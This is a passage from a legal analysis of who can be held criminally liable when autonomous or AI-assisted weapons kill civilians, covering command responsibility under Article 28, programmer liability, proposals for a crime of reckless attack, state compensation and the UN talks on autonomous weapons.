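Human Rights Watch also argued that commanders would rarely know enough to be liable. It applied the older tribunals' "reason to know" test, under which a commander must have had information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Without such information, a commander who negligently fails to investigate is not liable. Human Rights Watch noted that treaties word the doctrine slightly differently, but did not examine how the ICC's wording would affect the result, and the effect could be considerable. A commander who never asks for the weapon's test results has received no alarming information and would probably escape liability under the older test, but might well be negligent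 under Article 28.

Human Rights Watch asked whether one weapon's error would put a commander on notice about every weapon of that model. It probably should, at least in similar surroundings, because they all run the same software. It is less clear that a weapon mistaking a civilian for a soldier would put the commander on notice of a different failing, such as misjudging how much civilian harm an attack will cause.

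Spadaro accepts that the first malfunction may involve no crime by anyone, but argues that it puts both the officer and the superior on notice. The superior might then have to withdraw the weapon until engineers have reprogrammed it. But Article 28 requires that the superior knew, or should have known, that the troops were committing crimes or about to do so, and knowing about a malfunction is not the same as knowing about a crime. An officer who uses the weapon again, believing that a software update has fixed it, is not about to commit one. Malik and colleagues add that a weapon acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm is done. This lack of warning is a good defence for the first strike, but a weaker one after months of strike logs.

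The third objection concerns the duty to prevent or punish. Nobody can punish a robot, and a commander may be unable to stop one that acts in a fraction of a second or has lost its communications link. However, a commander can take most of the useful measures before the weapon is switched on. Drawing on the Bemba trial judgment, Spadaro suggests training operators in how the weapon fails and how to deactivate it, limiting where and for how long they may use it, and requiring reports on each attack. Human Rights Watch concedes in a footnote that a commander can always choose not to deploy the weapon. It argues that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it, but that argument does not apply when a crime is foreseeable.

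If the captain is the subordinate, the colonel can also discipline the captain or refer the case to prosecutors, but can never take either step if the subordinate is the weapon. Spadaro uses this to show that a weapon cannot be a subordinate, because effective control is defined by the ability to take such steps.

Human Rights Watch's last objection is that a commander may lack effective control because of the weapon's speed, a programming error or a broken communications link. Spadaro sees a more basic difficulty, because controlling a tool is different in kind from controlling people. The Bemba trial judges listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to promote and discipline members of the force and to ensure that they follow orders. A colonel in a regular army will normally have effective control over a captain. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that commanders can also withdraw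 an autonomous weapon, replace it or restrict it to a certain area. But commanders can do the same with a howitzer, which no one considers a subordinate.

Treating the captain as the subordinate therefore removes the objection about control and most of the objection about prevention and punishment. There is still no crime by the captain, however, if the captain honestly expected the weapon to hit only tanks.

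### "Digital subordinates" and the war in Gaza

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, take the opposite view from Spadaro. They want judges to treat military AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to "train" a system by having it properly designed and tested, and to monitor it and override it when necessary. They could be convicted if they should have known that it would cause unlawful attacks. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, since each controls part of what the system does. They believe courts could do this without a new treaty.

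Their case study is Israel's use of two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. Both are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, because a human formally approves the targets. Gospel identifies buildings and other structures to strike. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known militants, using data such as their WhatsApp groups and how often they change phones.

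Most of the reported facts come from journalists. According to *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet *Local Call*, Lavender at first marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that Lavender was wrong in up to 10 percent of cases, and that analysts often spent only about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

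Scharf and Bazzy's proposal does not fit the wording of Article 28, which covers crimes committed by "forces". Legal commentators take this term to mean organised armed forces, groups and units. Software is none of these, and it cannot commit a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI cannot be disciplined, so they transfer that part of the doctrine to the humans involved. They also write that the systems are "not sentient and are not making decisions autonomously", which is a good reason to look for the human who made the decision.

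Treating developers as commanders is no easier. A developer can influence which targets the software suggests, but cannot order soldiers to attack or punish them afterwards. A developer who supervises other people will usually do so as a civilian, so the stricter test applies. Judges who adopted the proposal would be rewriting Article 28, despite the Statute's general rule that crimes must be interpreted strictly.

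The reports from Gaza suggest more conventional cases. If Lavender marks a civilian as a militant and a strike follows, that person is the intended object of the attack, unlike the passengers on the bus. An analyst who trusts a system said to be 90 percent accurate can still claim to have believed the target was a militant. A senior commander who approved the whole procedure is more exposed to liability. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it, although a court might refuse to add up the risk across the whole list.

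Scharf and Bazzy also discuss reports that the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking militant. An order permitting this would be evidence of how much harm a human expected and was willing to cause. A prosecutor who could prove the order could base an excessive-attack charge on it, without having to argue that the software was anyone's subordinate.

### The programmer as accomplice

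Article 25(3)(c) of the Statute covers people who help others commit crimes, including by "providing the means", but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". A programmer who writes targeting software to earn a salary, or to help an army destroy tanks, does not have that purpose. Hassan and Osman (2023), in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility Under the Rome Statute*, conclude that those who supply the means for crimes by AI-based weapons are "highly likely" to be responsible under the provision, but their summary of it omits the purpose requirement, which is its most demanding condition.

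The older tribunals required less than the ICC does. According to Saxon, the Yugoslavia tribunal required only that a helper knew the help assisted the crime. An engineer who kept updating a weapon's software for an army, knowing that the army was using the weapon to hunt civilians, would have met that test. At the ICC, the engineer could argue that the purpose of the updates was to get paid. A prosecutor would probably do better with Article 25(3)(d), which covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group "acting with a common purpose", knowing that the group intends to commit it.

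ICC judges convicted Germain Katanga under Article 25(3)(d) in 2014 for contributing to the attack on Bogoro, partly by supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy see the case as a model for AI, and would treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict people who knowingly contributed to the system despite a substantial risk of unlawful harm. Katanga is a poor precedent. The militia he helped consisted of people who meant to attack civilians, whereas an army trying to hit tanks has no such purpose, and its software has no purpose in the legal sense. The Katanga judges also adopted the virtual certainty standard, so their judgment offers little support for convicting people who merely took a risk.

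A programmer who intends harm might secretly add buses to an autonomous weapon's list of targets. An officer who activates the weapon without knowing this commits no crime, so the programmer has not helped the officer commit one. But the programmer may be guilty as a perpetrator under Article 25(3)(a), which covers committing a crime "through another person". That person would be the officer, since the weapon is not a person.

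The other programmer sees the weapon mistake a bus for a tank in one test out of 50, tells nobody and approves it for delivery. This programmer does not want any bus to be hit, and so lacks the purpose that Article 25(3)(c) requires. The programmer is also not virtually certain that any given activation will kill civilians. Human Rights Watch adds that programmers may know less than commanders about the conditions the weapon will face, which makes it even harder to prove that they intended an unlawful attack. Under the current Statute, this programmer would very probably go free.

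Timing is another problem, because an act is a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict, and a programmer may finish work years before one begins. This matters less for an accomplice, since people often supply the means for a crime in advance. It matters more if the programmer is charged as the perpetrator, because the Elements of Crimes require the accused to have been aware of the facts that established the conflict. A programmer who released an update during the war would find it hard to deny that awareness.

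The prosecutor must also connect a particular programmer's work to the strike on the bus. Scharf and Bazzy point out that these systems are often built by teams whose members each know only part of the design, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a system worked at the time if it has since changed. Investigators could probably trace a deliberate instruction to attack buses, but it would be much harder to trace an error that arose from thousands of training images that dozens of people had collected and labelled.

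A prosecutor who charged the programmer's manager would again rely on Article 28, which sets a stricter test for civilian superiors than for military commanders. The manager must have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated a crime by the programmer. If the programmer's silence about the failed tests was not a crime, the manager is not responsible under Article 28 for allowing it.

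## Changing the law to cover risk-taking

Under the Rome Statute, an officer who activates an autonomous weapon knowing that it may mistake a bus for a tank will usually escape conviction. So will a programmer who kept quiet about a failed test. Both knowingly risked other people's lives. The table compares the main proposals for dealing with such cases.

| Change | What it would do about the bus | Who would have to agree | Main difficulty |
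|---|---|---|---|
| Read risk-taking into the crime of attacking civilians | Convict an officer who foresaw and accepted that the weapon might attack a bus | ICC judges | Judges must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused |
| Lower the default rule in Article 30 | Convict anyone who knowingly took an unjustified risk of the deaths | 110 of the 125 member states | Few states ratify general amendments |
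| Add a crime of reckless attack to Article 8 | Convict the same officer of a separate offence | Each state for itself | Armies that use the weapons can stay outside |
| Use national law | Convict some risk-takers, depending on the country | One parliament | Only that country's courts apply it |
| Make the state pay | Compensate the families | The state that used the weapon, or many states by treaty | No individual answers for the deaths |
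| Ban the weapon | Keep it off the road, or make its use an offence | States that join a treaty | The leading military powers object |

### A wider reading of "intentionally"

Judges could interpret the crime of "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians more broadly, without any vote by states. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) argues for a reading that includes dolus eventualis and recklessness. Bo argues that a person who uses AI in an attack, knowing that it may hit civilians and accepting that risk, does something criminal that a rule limited to deliberate attacks does not cover.

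Suppose an officer knows that in this region the weapon mistakes one bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Buses use the road every hour, and the officer activates the weapon without caring whether it hits one. A court could convict the officer on Bo's reading.

The case law leaves a little room to cover risk-taking. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, notes that the Katanga trial judges treated the requirement that civilians be the "object of the attack" as an element of conduct. The virtual certainty test therefore does not apply to it, and the Statute does not specify whether someone who accepts that an attack may be directed at civilians "means to engage" in attacking them.

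But the same judges required the accused to be aware that the people attacked were civilians. An officer who thinks the next vehicle might be a bus does not have that awareness. Under Article 22(2), judges must also construe crimes strictly, may not extend a definition by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favor of the accused. A prosecutor therefore cannot win by showing that "intentionally" might cover accepting a risk. If the ordinary methods of interpretation leave two tenable readings, the officer is entitled to the narrower one. The ICC has already rejected dolus eventualis under Article 30, and it would probably reject it here too.

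The American law professor Jens David Ohlin raised a different objection in 2013, in *Targeting and the Concept of Intent*. The law of war always forbids attacks aimed at civilians, but it forbids incidental harm to them only when that harm is excessive. A pilot who bombs an arms depot may foresee and accept that people next door will die. If accepting that risk amounts to intending to attack them, the distinction disappears and many lawful strikes become crimes.

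This objection is strong in the pilot's case but weaker in the bus case. The people next door to the depot die in an attack on the depot, whereas the weapon selects the bus itself as its target. Judges could confine the wider reading to the risk of selecting a civilian target and leave incidental harm to the existing rule, but they would still have to reconcile that reading with Article 22.

Bo concedes that even if they did, most people who work with these systems would escape liability. Dolus eventualis and recklessness both require the accused to perceive the risk, and working with software changes what people perceive. A supervisor who has watched a system identify 300 tanks correctly may know in a general way that software makes mistakes, without considering that the next vehicle it flags could be a bus. The Asser Institute (2021), the Dutch research centre where Bo worked, suggests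 in its summary of the article that military AI could add to the fog of war instead of reducing it. The wider reading, like every proposal based on recklessness, would cover an officer who knows of the risk and does not care, but not one who trusts the machine too much to notice it.

### Amending Article 30 or Article 8

An amendment would avoid the problem of strict construction, because it would change the definition itself. Under Article 121, member states first have to adopt it by consensus or by a two-thirds majority, which is currently 84 of 125. The rules for its entry into force then depend on which article it amends.

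An amendment to Article 30 takes effect for every member of the Court one year after seven-eighths of them ratify it. The Court has 125 members, so the amendment needs 110 ratifications, and 16 states could block it by not ratifying. Seven members have given notice that they will leave during 2027. If they all leave and no state joins, the amendment would need 104 ratifications from 118 members. Once the amendment has enough ratifications, a member that rejects it may leave the Court immediately.

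States' record with this procedure is discouraging. In 2015 they adopted an amendment deleting Article 124, which lets a new member refuse the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. Eleven years later, fewer than 30 states have ratified the amendment, even though it threatens hardly anyone.

Lowering the mental standard in Article 30 is also a poorly targeted way to deal with autonomous weapons. It would change the law for murder charges against militia leaders who don't use these weapons. But it might not affect the most obvious charge, attacking civilians, because that crime's own definition includes the word "intentionally". Recklessly killing the bus passengers could then count as murder, but not as the crime of attacking civilians.

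A new offence in Article 8, which lists the war crimes, could be much narrower. It would take effect for each state a year after that state accepted it, even if few others did. A 2019 amendment that made starving civilians a war crime in civil wars is in force for about 20 states. However, the Court may not prosecute a new crime committed by a national of a member state that has not accepted the amendment, or on that state's territory. When states added weapons offences in 2010, they recorded their understanding that the same limit would apply to countries outside the Court. The Court could then not prosecute an American or Russian officer, even if the bus burned in a country that had accepted the amendment.

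States could also try to change the Elements of Crimes, which needs a two-thirds vote but no ratification. But Article 9 requires the Elements to be consistent with the Statute, and an element of recklessness would be hard to reconcile with the word "intentionally".

### What a new crime would punish

Ohlin returned to the subject in *The Combatant's Stance*, a 2016 article on autonomous weapons. He argued that a commander can be guilty of a war crime committed through such a weapon, regardless of the machine's moral status. But the commander's fault will often be recklessness, which international criminal law has few ways to deal with. Ohlin proposed treating reckless crimes as a distinct and less serious category, much as domestic law separates manslaughter from murder.

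Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, and the journalist Azmat Khan make a case for recklessness liability that does not depend on weapons being autonomous. Their article *"Mistakes" in War* draws on the US military's own assessments of air strikes that reportedly killed civilians, including more than 1,300 that Khan had obtained. They argue that many of the deaths the military called accidental resulted from recurring failures. If so, the people who ran those operations could have foreseen further deaths and prevented some of them. An army with strike logs from an autonomous weapon would have even less excuse for failing to do so.

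The Statute contains neither a crime of reckless attack nor one of indiscriminate attack, and states would have to choose which to add. A crime of indiscriminate attack would focus on the nature of the attack. It would cover an officer who releases into a city a weapon that cannot distinguish buses from tanks, but would hardly cover one whose normally accurate weapon fails once. A crime of reckless attack could cover both officers if each knew of a substantial risk and had no good reason to take it.

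The case may depend on whether there was a good reason to take the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon picks the wrong vehicle once in 200 engagements and human gunners do so once in 100. An officer who chooses the weapon has halved that risk, and a court could hardly call the choice unjustified. If the software instead mistook one bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, the same choice would be much harder to defend. McDougall similarly argues that if a weapon has passed its legal review and extensive testing, and its learning software then does something nobody predicted, it is not clear that the operator departed from what a reasonable person would have done.

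### Who would take the blame?

The main objection to lowering the standard, according to McDougall, is that it would produce scapegoats, such as a captain who switched on a badly designed weapon under orders. Geoffrey Corn and Neha Jain each try to answer this by proposing a different defendant. Corn would prosecute the officials who buy the weapon and bring it into service, for foreseeable failures in reviewing it. Jain would prosecute the commander who authorises its use in a particular operation and who "should have been aware" of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Jain's test amounts to gross negligence, because it can reach a commander who never noticed the risk. Both expect the threat of prosecution to make people more careful, even if few trials follow.

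These are better defendants than the captain. But as McDougall points out, both proposals apply only if somebody was careless. If everyone did the required checks and the weapon still burned a bus, nobody could be convicted under Corn's proposal or Jain's.

If a crime requires recklessness, meaning that the accused knew of the risk, officers have a reason not to learn about it. A colonel who reads a test report describing the risk can be reckless, but may only be negligent if he leaves it unread. Jain's standard removes that incentive, but it also allows people to be imprisoned for risks they failed to consider. Many criminal lawyers already find it hard to call someone who knowingly takes a risk a war criminal, a label most people associate with massacres, and they would find it harder to apply the label to someone who was merely thoughtless. A separate offence with a lower sentence would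 reduce this problem but not remove it.

Armies also have reason to worry that the change would deter lawful attacks. Fear of a trial might lead an officer to shell a target instead of using an autonomous weapon, and the shelling could kill more civilians. The requirement that the risk be unjustified should prevent most such cases, because an officer who used the weapon could argue that the alternatives were worse. But it will do so only if officers trust judges to assess those alternatives, years later, as they appeared at the time.

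### Countries that already accept less

National parliaments need not copy Article 30, and some have not. Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law takes its general rules from ordinary criminal law, where intent includes dolus eventualis. A German court could therefore convict an officer who accepted that the weapon might attack a bus, but not one who saw the risk and sincerely trusted that the road would be empty, because German law treats that as a form of negligence. For excessive attacks, the code's requirement for intent is as strict as the Statute's, because the attacker must expect with certainty that the attack will cause disproportionate harm.

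Changing the law to cover risk-taking may make little difference, as one German case shows. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in an American air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of civilians who had gathered around the tankers. Federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they concluded that Klein had believed only insurgents were there. Dolus eventualis did not cover him because someone who is convinced that no civilians are present has not accepted their deaths.

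Australia's Criminal Code goes further, because its offence of attacking civilians does not specify a state of mind for the element that civilians were the object of the attack. A prosecutor could argue that recklessness is enough, since that is the code's default for a circumstance or result when an offence specifies no state of mind. The defence would reply that choosing an object is part of the conduct, for which the code requires intention. The prosecutor also needs the Attorney-General's written consent to bring the case, which gives the government some control over trials of its own soldiers.

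Neither code can help the ICC, which applies its own Statute. The states most likely to use autonomous weapons can also leave their laws unchanged.

### Making the state pay

Another approach is strict liability, under which a defendant is liable for harm without any proof of intent or carelessness. Mia Swart has discussed it as a response to autonomous weapons, as have Williams and Westlake (2025). It is a poor basis for prison sentences because it would convict careful officers along with careless ones, but it makes more sense as a rule about who pays compensation.

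Rebecca Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts* proposed such a rule. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof would make states liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The family of a bus passenger would have a claim against the government that deployed the weapon, without having to establish whether the captain, the colonel or a programmer was to blame. Having to pay for every such strike would also give governments a reason to buy better software.

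States are already responsible for their armies' breaches of international law, and McDougall notes that this responsibility does not normally depend on intent, but victims' families lack a court to hear their claims. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch accepts that responsibility is relatively easy to assign to the state, but describes how American law blocks such claims. The US government is immune from claims over combat activities and over harm that occurs abroad, and its contractors often share that immunity. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter. American courts dismissed suits by the victims' heirs against both the government and the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence system. The US government later agreed to pay the families in a settlement with Iran, but did not admit legal liability.

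A no-fault compensation scheme would make such payments routine. Relatives would have to prove only that the weapon had caused the harm, as people injured by vaccines do under some existing schemes. *Mind the Gap* gives three reasons why this is inadequate. First, few governments would agree to it. Second, countries usually create these schemes for products whose social value justifies their dangers, and *Mind the Gap* doubts that autonomous weapons qualify. Third, no-fault compensation assigns no blame, and offers little deterrence or recognition that the victims were wronged.

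The last reason explains why payment cannot replace a criminal trial, but it is not a reason to refuse payment. If the bus was hit because of an error no one could have foreseen, no one should be convicted under any of the proposals above, and compensation may be all the families can get.

### A ban, and the talks in Geneva

In 2015, Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. *Mind the Gap* argues that limits on where armies may use these weapons would not last. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that soldiers could lawfully fire them at a target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas.

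McDougall thinks the accountability gap is the wrong argument for a ban on autonomous weapons. States can amend criminal law if they want to close the gap, so the gap is no basis for deciding whether to prohibit the weapons. On this view, states should first decide which weapons armies may lawfully use, then adapt criminal law to that decision.

That order would also help prosecutors. The Statute already makes it a crime to use certain prohibited weapons, such as poison, and states added blinding lasers to Article 8 in 2017. If states banned a class of autonomous weapons and made its use a crime in the same way, a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knowingly used such a weapon, but not that the officer expected anyone on a bus to die. Hin-Yan Liu draws a comparison with child soldiers. International law does not hold them responsible for their crimes but punishes the adults who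 put them into the war.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts particular arms. In 2018 its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December, repeated this and added that states "must ensure individual accountability" in line with their obligations under the law of war. The draft does not create a crime or alter the mental element of an existing one. A rule that humans remain responsible "in accordance with applicable international law" still depends on Article 30's requirements of intent and knowledge.

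Some of the draft's practical measures could matter more. It would have states train personnel in the weapon's limitations, restrict how many engagements it may carry out on its own, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. An officer who had been taught that the software can misidentify buses as tanks could not easily deny knowing the risk. If states created a crime of reckless attack, that knowledge could be enough for a conviction.

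The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the report included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

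The review conference met in Geneva that November. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, "elaborate" replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The conference agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

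Løvold concludes that governments that want such rules will have to seek them elsewhere. They have done so before with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.
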